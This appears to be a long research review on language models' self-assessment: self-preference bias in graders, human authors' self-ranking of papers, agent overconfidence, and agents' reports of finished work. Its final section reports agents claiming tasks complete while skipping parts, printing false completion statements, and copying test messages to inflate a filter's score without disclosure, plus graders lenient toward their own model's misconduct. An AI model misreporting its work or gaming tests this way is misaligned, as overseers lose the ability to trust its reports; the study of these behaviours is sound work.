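Chae and colleagues wanted material with no recognisable prose style, so they gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story elements (events, characters, settings and styles) and had each model repeatedly choose the 20 that would be most useful for a single story. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the result would be worth telling. Without author labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges whose scores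 barely varied.

For the main experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally in the unlabelled round. The judge then saw each selection separately, sometimes labelled "your own selection" and sometimes labelled as the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, while its true source made a difference of only 0.02. The label most affected scores for originality (0.53) and for how far the elements depended on each other (0.57).

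The unlabelled scores show which way each label moved the result:

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Average of all ten judges | +0.15 | −0.28 | 0.43 |

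All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. On average, about two-thirds of the gap came from marking down work labelled as by "another language model", and the rest from marking up work labelled as their own. This split is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers chose the pairs by their unlabelled scores, and a score that was high or low partly by chance tends to move back towards the average when the judge scores the item again.

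A user who tells a model that its story came from another model could get a score that is too low, if the unlabelled score was about right. Leaving the author out seems safer than naming a false one. But nobody compared the judges' scores with human ratings, so we don't know whether the unlabelled score was accurate. If it was two points too high, a false label that lowered it would make it more accurate.

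If a model favors its own work, that can also change its answer when a user asks whether its rewrite of a paragraph is better than the original.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on 90 research proposals. The same ten models had written the proposals, and a different model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on the review form from Si and colleagues' work on research ideas. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It had no clear effect on expected effectiveness, and it lowered feasibility by 0.12, so a single correction for ownership would not suit every question on a review form. Perhaps the judges treated proposals labelled as their own as more daring and therefore harder to carry out, but the experiment did not test this.

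### Telling a model that it is a different model

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed what they told a model about its own identity, whereas the previous experiments changed the stated author of a text.

The first experiment was a word-association task. A model saw two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and had to put one of them after each of 16 words, half of them good ("love", "success") and half bad ("hate", "failure"). On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched good words with their own name and bad words with the other name 87% to 98% of the time, where 50% would show no preference. When the researchers used GPT-4o through its developer interface, the figure fell to between 51% and 53%.

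Lehr and colleagues suspected that the website gives the model hidden instructions that include its name, while the developer interface does not. When they added one line correctly telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned, at 91% to 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it made the pairing that favoured GPT less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference also followed the assigned name, though less completely. The effect appeared with an invented model called Kingo too.

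The preference was far weaker when the models had something to evaluate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job applicants who praised one model and dismissed its rival, and security software and medical chatbots that ran on one model or the other. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an applicant who praised GPT 5.17 points and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it gave the same applicants 5.05 and 5.12. Across 12 such comparisons, changing the model's stated identity moved the difference between the two options by an average of 0.32 points (range 0.06 to 0.70).

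The word task probably makes a slight preference look extreme. The model has to choose between two names with no other information, so even a weak association can determine nearly every choice. When it scores an applicant, it can also use the applicant's description.

None of these ratings concerned the model's own writing, and the models are now old. A study of self-scores that uses the developer interface without naming the model may miss a bias towards the model's name that users of the public website would encounter.

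### Anthropic's tests of its own graders

Anthropic uses its Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour, so a grader that favoured Claude could let misconduct go unnoticed. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test for this bias. A small Claude model generated transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic then asked larger or newer models to score how safe the behaviour was, telling them that the transcript came either from Claude or from another company's leading model.

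Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the prompt named Claude as the author, especially if its instructions also stated that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports a clear bias toward Claude, the first since Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts, all of which showed misconduct, 0.1 points higher when the prompt attributed them to Claude. It is hard to grade an agent generously when it has plainly lied to a user, so the same grader might be more lenient about a weak ending to a story.

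The test also can't separate a grader's favouritism towards its own model from the effect of that model's reputation. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Saraf and colleagues in which models from several companies scored blog posts higher when they were attributed to Claude and lower when they were attributed to Gemini. A Claude grader that is more lenient towards "Claude" may be responding to the name as any other model would. Anthropic could check this by giving the same transcripts and labels to graders from other companies. Chae and colleagues avoided the problem by not naming any model.

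A model that shows only a small bias when grading transcripts may still misstate its confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no separate section on self-recognition bias, but it reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

### Reviewing code under different names

*The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 study of coding agents, found that they had no meaningful preference for code attributed to their own company. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to grade 25 pieces of Python code at five levels of quality, and attributed each piece at random to Claude, to OpenAI's Codex, to a human programmer or to nobody. Claude graded code labelled as Claude's and as Codex's about equally. GPT-5.3, which was running in Codex, slightly preferred the Codex label to the Claude one. Both gave their highest grades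 to code with the human label.

The study's other experiments make it unlikely that this happened because the agents lacked information about which model they were, as GPT-4o did in Lehr and colleagues' developer-interface test. When the same agents wrote programs that needed an AI service, Claude chose its own company's more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose its own company's. When they designed a system with a single AI judge, they nearly always chose themselves as the judge.

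Much of Claude's preference came from the software around the model. Inside Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.6 chose itself as the judge 92% of the time, even when the prompt recommended a competitor. Without the tool, it chose itself 7% of the time. An agent can therefore favour its own company when choosing a product and still show no such preference when grading code. The grading result would be more convincing with a margin of error, since a sample of 25 pieces of code might be too small to detect an effect as small as the one in Mythos 5.1.

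### Why the effects differ in size

The table expresses each average effect as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Experiment | What the models judged | Average advantage for "own" work | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Confidence in exam answers | 0.16 to 0.27 | 16% to 27% |
| Chae and colleagues, story elements | Creative quality | 0.43 | 7% |
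| Chae and colleagues, proposals | Overall research quality | 0.20 | 2% |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Safety of an agent's behaviour | 0.1 | 1% |
| *The Quiet Bundling* | Code quality | None found | About 0% |

These studies used different models, tasks and labels, so comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between them. Chae and colleagues used the same ten judges for two tasks, and the effect was much smaller for full proposals than for lists of story elements. The label may matter more when the work gives the judge less information, since a proposal explains its method but a judge has to imagine the story from a list. If so, the effect on a finished story could be smaller than 7%, although judging a story depends more on taste than judging a proposal does.

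The effect also depends on the form of the question: with the same models and exam answers, it averaged 0.27 when models were asked for a phrase and 0.16 when it was measured by the probability of "true". A model has some reason to be more confident in an answer it chose, but little reason to give a story a higher score for having written it.

Chae and colleagues changed only the label and kept the text in the same place, which shows that attribution matters by itself. Placing the text in the assistant's turn may have a stronger effect than a label, because it makes the text part of the model's own earlier output in the conversation. It is unknown whether position adds to the effect of the label, but a researcher could test this by leaving an answer in the user's turn and stating that the model wrote it.

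Newer models still seem to have the problem. Anthropic's results improved from Haiku 4.5 to Mythos Preview and then worsened slightly, and Chae and colleagues found a label effect in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 showed a bias in both the story task and Anthropic's transcripts, so its preference for its own work was not limited to one kind of material.

### The missing experiment

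No experiment has yet combined swapped author labels with expert ratings of finished fiction. A researcher could have a model write 125 short stories and pay five experienced fiction readers to rate each one without knowing who wrote it. In separate conversations, the model would then score each story with no author named, and with the story attributed to itself, to another model and to the user. It would also score comparable stories by other authors, some with true labels and some with false ones. In further conversations, the researcher would move the text between the assistant's turn and the user's turn while keeping the stated author the same.

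With 125 stories, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, if the difference between a story's scores under two labels has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The readers are the main expense, because each model's own stories require 625 readings.

The panel's ratings would show how much the label matters to a user. Suppose the model gives its stories an average of 7.7 when the prompt says it wrote them, 7.5 when no author is named and 7.2 when the prompt credits another model. If the panel's average is 5.5, hiding the author removes only 0.2 of a 2.2-point error. If the panel's average is 7.5, hiding the author makes the model's scores right on average, and crediting another model makes them 0.3 points too low. The researchers should also check whether any of the labels brings the model's ranking of the stories closer to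 the panel's.

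## What happens when authors score their own work?

Researchers who submit papers to a conference are in much the same position as a model that scores its own story. They know the work well and want it to succeed, but a few other readers will judge it. Surveys of these researchers give a realistic standard for self-scoring by models.

### Forecasting acceptance

In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Shortly after the deadline, authors estimated the chance that each of their papers would be accepted. The survey question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%. The median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

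Rastogi and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. An author who copied the 21% from the question would have scored 0.19 on average. Authors senior enough to oversee reviewing at the conference scored 0.33, those invited as reviewers scored 0.36, and the rest did worse. Low forecasts were fairly accurate. Above 35%, where most forecasts fell by a wide margin, papers with higher forecasts were not more likely to be accepted.

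Authors submitted only about a quarter of the possible forecasts. The papers by those who replied weren't unusually good, since the conference accepted 27% of them. Some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, although the organisers had promised confidentiality. Gardner and colleagues came closer to a self-score in an earlier survey, in which they asked 60 authors at an engineering education conference to rate their own papers. Of these authors, 75% gave a rating above their reviewers' average.

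Authors were much better at ranking their papers than at forecasting, where a fixed guess would have beaten them. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time. A second committee would have done only slightly better. NeurIPS sent a tenth of that year's papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. At that rate, a second committee that broke ties by tossing a coin would rank an accepted and a rejected paper in the same order as the first committee about 70% of the time.

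Their rankings were still far from reliable. Two co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference. Each co-author presumably knew both papers better than any reviewer, so more knowledge of the work would not have settled which paper was better.

### Ranking papers at ICML

In 2023, ICML, another leading machine learning conference, asked authors with several submissions to rank them. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,342 of these rankings, covering 2,592 papers. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the authors' top-ranked papers an average of 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. ICML accepted 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones.

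The authors also predicted fairly well how often reviewers would contradict them. On average, they estimated a 36.6% chance that their bottom-ranked paper would score at least as high as their top-ranked one, and this happened to 42.2% of them. They were overconfident by only about 6 points, while the average NeurIPS forecast was too high by 42. The comparison is loose because the two groups of authors were different, but it suggests that people are more realistic when they compare their own works with each other than when they predict how one of them will do.

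*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own papers also predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. According to Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, top-ranked papers received twice as many citations as bottom-ranked ones over 16 months. Authors may have caused part of this difference by giving more talks about the papers they liked best.

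### How a ranking corrects noisy scores

The statistician Weijie Su, who also worked on the ICML experiment, devised a way to combine an author's ranking with reviewers' scores. Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, calls it the *isotonic mechanism*. It keeps the scores as close as possible to the reviewers' while making them follow the author's order. If the author ranks paper A above B and B above C, and the reviewers' scores are *y*, the mechanism finds the scores *r* that minimise

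$$(y_A-r_A)^2+(y_B-r_B)^2+(y_C-r_C)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_A \ge r_B \ge r_C$$

Suppose a very large number of reviewers would give the three papers 7, 6 and 4 on average, but the few reviewers who read them give 6, 8 and 3.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7 | 6 | 4 | |
| Reviewers' scores | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Scores after an honest ranking | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

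The author ranks A first, but the reviewers score B higher. The mechanism replaces both scores with their average, 7, and leaves C's score unchanged because it already fits the author's ranking. The total squared error falls from 6 to 2. An honest ranking by an author who knows the true order never increases this error.

In the ICML data, Su and colleagues took one reviewer's score for each paper, corrected it with the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The corrections reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how the researchers combined co-authors' rankings. Rastogi and colleagues object that the mechanism treats an author's ranking as a gold standard even though co-authors often disagree. The reduction in error partly answers this objection, because it suggests that a flawed ranking can still help.

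But the improvement probably overstates how much the authors knew, because averaging noisy scores reduces error even when the ranking is wrong. If the reviewers had given A a 9 and B a 5, an author who wrongly ranked B first would also have moved both scores to 7 and cut the error from 6 to 2.

### When honesty pays

An author who wants high scores will inflate any exact grades they are asked to give. A ranking is harder to exploit because the mechanism only moves points between papers. In the example, the scores add up to 17 before and after the correction, whatever ranking the author gives.

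Su's argument for honesty depends on how authors value those points. Suppose the author's payoff is the sum of the squared final scores, so going from 8 to 9 is worth more than going from 3 to 4. Suppose also that the errors on A and B were just as likely to be reversed, giving scores of 9, 5 and 3. The author has to submit the ranking before seeing any reviews.

| Reviewers' scores for A, B and C | Payoff for ranking A first (honest) | Payoff for ranking B first |
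|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 3 | 107 | 109 |
| 9, 5, 3 | 115 | 107 |
| Average | 111 | 108 |

The dishonest ranking gives the author slightly higher utility with the first set of scores, but the honest one gives higher utility on average. An author with this utility function wants the scores to stay far apart. The mechanism pulls them together whenever the reviewers contradict the ranking, which they are less likely to do when the ranking is honest.

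The proof assumes that the author knows the true order, that the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, and that each extra point is worth at least as much to the author as the one before. Su defends the last assumption by noting that a best-paper award brings far more attention than an ordinary acceptance. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) concedes that this assumption is hard to justify in general and proposes using the method to choose awards, where the assumption is more plausible.

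Adjusting review scores to match an author's ranking of their own papers fails when the author just wants as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) shows that such an author should rank an outstanding paper last. Suppose reviewers give three papers 8, 5 and 5, and the conference accepts anything that scores at least 6. An honest ranking gets one paper in. If the author ranks the best paper last, the mechanism averages all three scores to 6 and the conference accepts them all. Zhang and colleagues instead propose reviewing the papers in the author's order and, in the simplest version, stopping at the first rejection. An author who put a weak paper first would then risk the strong one never being reviewed.

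Real authors have other reasons to rank their papers dishonestly. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of favouring a paper by a student who is about to graduate. In the 2023 survey, when rankings did not affect decisions, 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it did. ICML now uses rankings cautiously. In 2026 it flagged papers whose scores the mechanism would change a lot, so that the people overseeing the reviews could check them again. It did not tell them whether the author thought the score was too high or too low.

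A developer could try the same method on a model's stories, by paying for one reader per story and using the model's ranking to correct the scores. That would help most if the model could put its own stories in the right order. If training rewarded the model for the number of stories that cleared a threshold, it would also have a reason to rank its best story last. A user with only one lighthouse story can't use the method at all. Su proves that no question about a single item's quality can guarantee an honest answer from an author who benefits from a high score. (A model trained with a proper scoring rule is in a different position, because its reward depends on the accuracy of the score.)

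### Agents that graded their own programs

The clearest recent self-scores from models come from ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, an AI agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then measure how much of the original behaviour the new program reproduces. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 study mainly about whether agents can estimate how long they take, also asked the agents to score their work from 0 to 100.

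The first experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In each task, the agent had instructions to print a self-score, "estimated from your own sense of effort", before it stopped. Both agents overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. Their self-scores had little relation to how well they had done on each task, and they gave high scores even to failures.

In the second experiment, the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered the question "How well did you do?" in a new turn, only after finishing their work. Sol overrated itself by 7 points, while Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15. The last column of the table adds each error to the average test result.

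| Model | When it gave its score | Average test result | Error in self-score | Implied average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Same turn | 61 | About +20 | About 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same turn | 65 | About +20 | About 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Separate turn | 82 | +7 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Separate turn | 97 | −11 to −15 | 82 to 86 |

The implied self-scores are approximate, but they range over only about 8 points, while the test results range over 36. Opus 5 gave itself roughly the same average as Opus 4.8, which had done far worse on the tests. Opus 5 may therefore have appeared to underrate itself mostly because of a tendency to answer "about 85", which was too high for the older model and too low for the newer one. A model that averages 97 also has almost no room to overrate itself.

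Opus 5 overrated its worst work. When asked to rebuild PHP, a large programming language, the two newer agents scored 7 and 14.5 on the tests. Each recognised that the work had gone badly and gave itself about 70. Sol also gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that passed fewer than half the tests.

The researchers changed the model, the timing and the wording together, so we can't tell why the errors changed direction. "Your own sense of effort" could mean how hard the agent had tried, and a follow-up question about how well it did might suggest that something was wrong. Anthropic's training may also have made Opus 5 more cautious. Ownership bias could affect the answers in either format, since the agent is judging its own earlier program in both. Testing each model with both prompts, in both positions, would separate most of these explanations.

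### Harder questions, more overconfidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. A self-score that stays the same regardless of quality is an extreme case, since it is too high for bad work and too low for good work.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy, following a plan published before the study. Across six sets of questions, the models' confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

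Sets of questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers also devised a test that changes only difficulty. They tell a model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at which the person died and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability. For the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The models' confidence therefore rose by only 46 points from the narrowest margin to the widest, while the true probability rose by 82.

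The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, than in the six chat models. On the lifespan test, the reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence when the true figure was 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%. All 11 models are now old, and the later ProgramBench results show that reasoning models can still be badly wrong about longer work.

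To check whether a model's scores for its own stories are calibrated, researchers should sort the stories by self-score and look at the panel's ratings. Sorting by panel rating instead makes even a perfectly calibrated model appear to have the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues didn't need to sort by results because they set the difficulty in advance, which nobody can do with the quality of a story. Suppose panel ratings average 5 and the model's self-scores, which are calibrated, correlate with them at 0.5. Stories that the panel rates 3 will then have an average self-score of 4.5, and stories it rates 7 will have an average self-score of 5.5. The model appears to overrate its worst stories and underrate its best, but only because its self-scores don't predict all the differences in panel ratings. The PHP example has the same weakness, because it stands out for its terrible test results.

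### Before, during and after the work

An author should know more about a piece of work after finishing it than before starting. In a study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, people and four chatbots estimated their scores before and after answering trivia questions, predicting football games and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account of the study for the university, reports that both were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates towards their actual scores, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident.

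Gemini was the worst case. It expected to identify 10 of 20 sketches and identified fewer than one on average, yet it estimated afterwards that it had got 14 right. Neither Gemini nor the people received feedback on their answers. People usually notice when they can't make out a drawing, but Gemini seems to have treated producing an answer as a sign of success. According to Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the same study also found that models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better.

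Barkan and colleagues tracked the confidence of ten models through 499 software repair tasks. After every action, such as running a command, the model estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. At first, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, so their forecasts separated successes from failures better. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they were failing too, and this improvement disappeared. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

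Feedback on earlier attempts helped somewhat. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, the models predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated probabilities only a little, but it learned to turn down about half the jobs and began to make money. A model's choices can therefore be more realistic than the probabilities it states.

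Other studies disagree about whether agents judge their success better after a task than before it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that agents' forecasts before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models as agents carrying out physical tasks, found that the models judged the final result more accurately afterwards than beforehand. Their confidence in those judgements also rose, so they remained overconfident.

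Differences in the evidence available to agents may explain some of this disagreement. An agent that was supposed to put a cup on a shelf can look at the shelf to check whether it succeeded, but one that has repaired software may have only its own code and the tests it wrote. If it misunderstood the problem, both may contain the same mistake.

### From checkable tasks to stories

A writer who finishes a story gets even less new evidence of its quality than a programmer gets about finished code, because a story can't crash or fail a test. Rereading can reveal continuity errors, but not how a stranger will react to the ending. We may therefore learn little about fiction from findings about how confidence changes during a task. Looking for continuity errors could help in the same way as looking for bugs, but a model told to find faults in a story's style may list some that readers don't see.

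Language models' self-scores should also respond weakly to quality, since this requires only that the scores follow quality imperfectly. Suppose a model gives nearly all its stories about an 8. If a panel rates them 5, the model overrates its work by 3 points. If a later version writes stories that earn 9s and still gives them 8s, it will appear to underrate its work, even though it is no better at judging itself. A developer who subtracted 3 points to correct the first version's scores would make the later version's scores 4 points too low.

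The sizes of the errors should not carry over to creative work. A score of 85 on ProgramBench can naturally be read as passing 85% of the hidden tests. An 85 for a story has no such fixed meaning, so part of any error could come from the model's guess about the scale. Models have also had many chances in training to learn how often their answers to factual questions are right, and far fewer to learn what a panel would think of their prose. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which studied models' self-assessments mostly on tasks with known answers, leaves open whether its patterns hold for long-form and creative work.

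Research papers are much closer to unverifiable work, so the results from human authors may be a better guide to how a model should judge its stories. They suggest having it rank several stories rather than score each one. But the authors compared separate projects that may have taken months, and drafts written from one prompt are harder to tell apart.

### Direct tests on open-ended work

Few studies have compared a model's scores for its own open-ended work with those of qualified people, and the best example concerns teaching rather than literature. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected 90 students' answers to beginner programming questions that asked them to describe in plain English what a piece of code does. OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on each answer, and nine teaching assistants together wrote another 270 pieces. Three of the researchers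 and a language model then independently scored all the feedback.

The researchers used a rubric with five criteria for good feedback: it had to acknowledge what the student got right, identify any flaw, suggest how to improve, avoid giving away the answer and use a suitable conversational tone. By their scores, o1's feedback was better on average than the teaching assistants', although one assistant often wrote the best piece. The model still scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did.

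Chen, Haldar and colleagues call this self-preference bias, but the term fits only if the model overrated its own feedback by more than it overrated the teaching assistants' feedback. Judging feedback also differs from judging fiction, because a reader can check whether feedback gives away the answer, and only the criterion about tone depends much on taste. If a model inflates its scores even with such specific criteria, there is little reason to expect it to inflate them less when it rates a story out of ten.

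The same paper describes two earlier studies in which GPT-4 graded its own teaching feedback. In one, by Koutcheme and colleagues, GPT-4 rated 99% of its feedback on programming problems as meeting all three of the study's criteria, compared with about 70% for GPT-3.5 and a small open model. Human experts had found GPT-4's grading of GPT-3.5's feedback too generous, so the 99% is probably too high as well. In the other, by Scarlatos and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own feedback on maths questions nearly perfect scores. Its verdicts agreed with human evaluators' 76% of the time, and the researchers suspected that it had inflated the results.

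The closest evidence for fiction comes from Tutone and colleagues, who had Llama 3.3 70B and human readers rate 100 stories by people and the 100 by other AI models. The table shows how many points higher the model's average rating was than the readers', on a five-point scale.

| Quality | Excess for stories by people | Excess for stories by AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Originality | 1.55 | 1.82 |
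| Novelty | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Surprise | 1.57 | 1.83 |
| Elaboration | 1.69 | 1.46 |

Most of the inflation applied to all the stories, regardless of who wrote them. The model added about half a point more to the AI stories for novelty and a quarter of a point more for originality and surprise, but nothing extra for creativity overall. Since every AI story got the maximum score for creativity, the scale's upper limit may have hidden a larger difference.

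Llama might score its own stories even more generously. It gave higher scores to stories whose wording it could predict more easily, especially for originality and novelty. Human readers showed the same tendency, but only weakly. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so it may overrate its own stories most on originality, the quality that the models in Modarres and colleagues' study judged best in other authors' work.

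## How do working agents describe what they have done?

People read the report a working agent writes when it stops and use it to decide whether to inspect the work itself. Few ask the agent to rate itself out of ten. Some claims in the report are about completeness, such as whether the agent ran the tests, and anyone with the files can check them. Others are about quality, and for an essay or a research plan only a reference panel could settle those. Nearly all the evidence concerns claims about completeness, and much of it comes from software tasks.

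### Reports that oversell

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes in detail how AI agents report on their work. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, works at the AI safety organisation and based the account mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave the models large jobs that were hard to check, and often left them to run unattended. They tended to skip the trickier parts and then say they had finished. Their reports listed what they had done at length, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned the gaps with little emphasis or not at all. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it was unsure whether it had done a good job.

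In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

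Models often acknowledged problems when asked directly. When Greenblatt asked whether a model had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. In one case, a model wrote a set of multi-step questions that gave away one of the intermediate answers. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then spotted the flaw as soon as he asked if there were any issues.

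He says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, although one of his examples comes close. He set up an agent that could stop only after printing a sentence like "I have thoroughly completed the task". The agent sometimes printed this when it wasn't true.

A second copy of the model can review the work, and Greenblatt found that this helped in straightforward cases. But after reading some write-ups, the reviewer wrongly concluded that a failed job had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheated also looked better while achieving less, so a reviewer's opinion of the quality could be a poor guide to real progress. A judge of creative work could be misled in the same way if it reads the author's note along with the story, so a developer who wants an opinion of the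 story should leave the note out.

All this is one expert's experience. Greenblatt expects that people who work closely with a model on ordinary software would see much less overselling, and some users told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. He also knew which model had done the work and decided for himself what counted as overselling. His account is good evidence that models oversell their work in real use, but it can't show how often other users would see this.

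### Four explanations

Greenblatt suspects that models try to look as if they have done well across many kinds of tasks, sometimes in ways that make their actual work worse. He calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*. He thinks it is more a jumble of learned habits than a deliberate plan, and that it comes mostly from training in which graders could not check the work properly.

Suppose the grader in such training gives 1 point for work that looks complete, half a point for an honest report of a gap, and nothing when it catches an unreported gap. If it catches a share *d* of unreported gaps, an agent that doesn't report a gap scores 1 − *d* on average. This is more than half a point whenever the grader misses more than half of the unreported gaps, so training will reinforce not reporting them. Graders presumably miss more gaps in work that no test can check, so the habit should be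 strongest there.

There are less worrying explanations. The model may lack the ability to notice the gap. It may be imitating the confident prose in which people announce finished work. Or it may have forgotten part of the instructions during a long job. These make different predictions:

| Explanation | When a user asks directly about gaps | When the model believes nobody will check | On short jobs |
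|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent-success-seeking | It admits them | It leaves out more | The problem remains |
| Limited ability | It still misses them | No change | The problem shrinks if the job is easier |
| Imitation of confident prose | It may admit them, because the question calls for a plainer kind of answer | No change | The problem remains |
| Forgetting | It misses them unless it rereads its work | No change | The problem mostly disappears |

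The immediate admissions are evidence against limited ability and forgetting as explanations, but weaker evidence than they seem. Asking about gaps directs the model's attention to them, so it may find one it had not noticed before. Models also tend to agree when accused.

A small experiment from August 2026 illustrates both the misbehaviour and this problem with admissions. A developer gave four models a spam filter's instructions and the messages used to test it, and asked for about ten new and varied examples to add to the instructions. Copying the test messages would raise the filter's score without improving the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied test messages in 11 of 20 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15 of 20. Gemini disclosed the copying in two of those runs, and Qwen never did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not copy in any of their 20 runs, though that result is compatible with a true rate of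 up to about 14%.

The developer then told every model that some of its examples looked identical to the test messages. Qwen went on copying in four of its 15 cases and Gemini in one of its 11. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 had copied nothing, yet neither disputed the accusation in any run. Some of Sonnet's examples did closely follow the pattern of the test messages, so the accusation had some basis in its case. Greenblatt noticed a similar effect when he asked a model to look for issues and it assumed there must be one. His direct question would be better evidence if he had also asked it of agents that had finished everything and counted how many reported gaps that did not exist.

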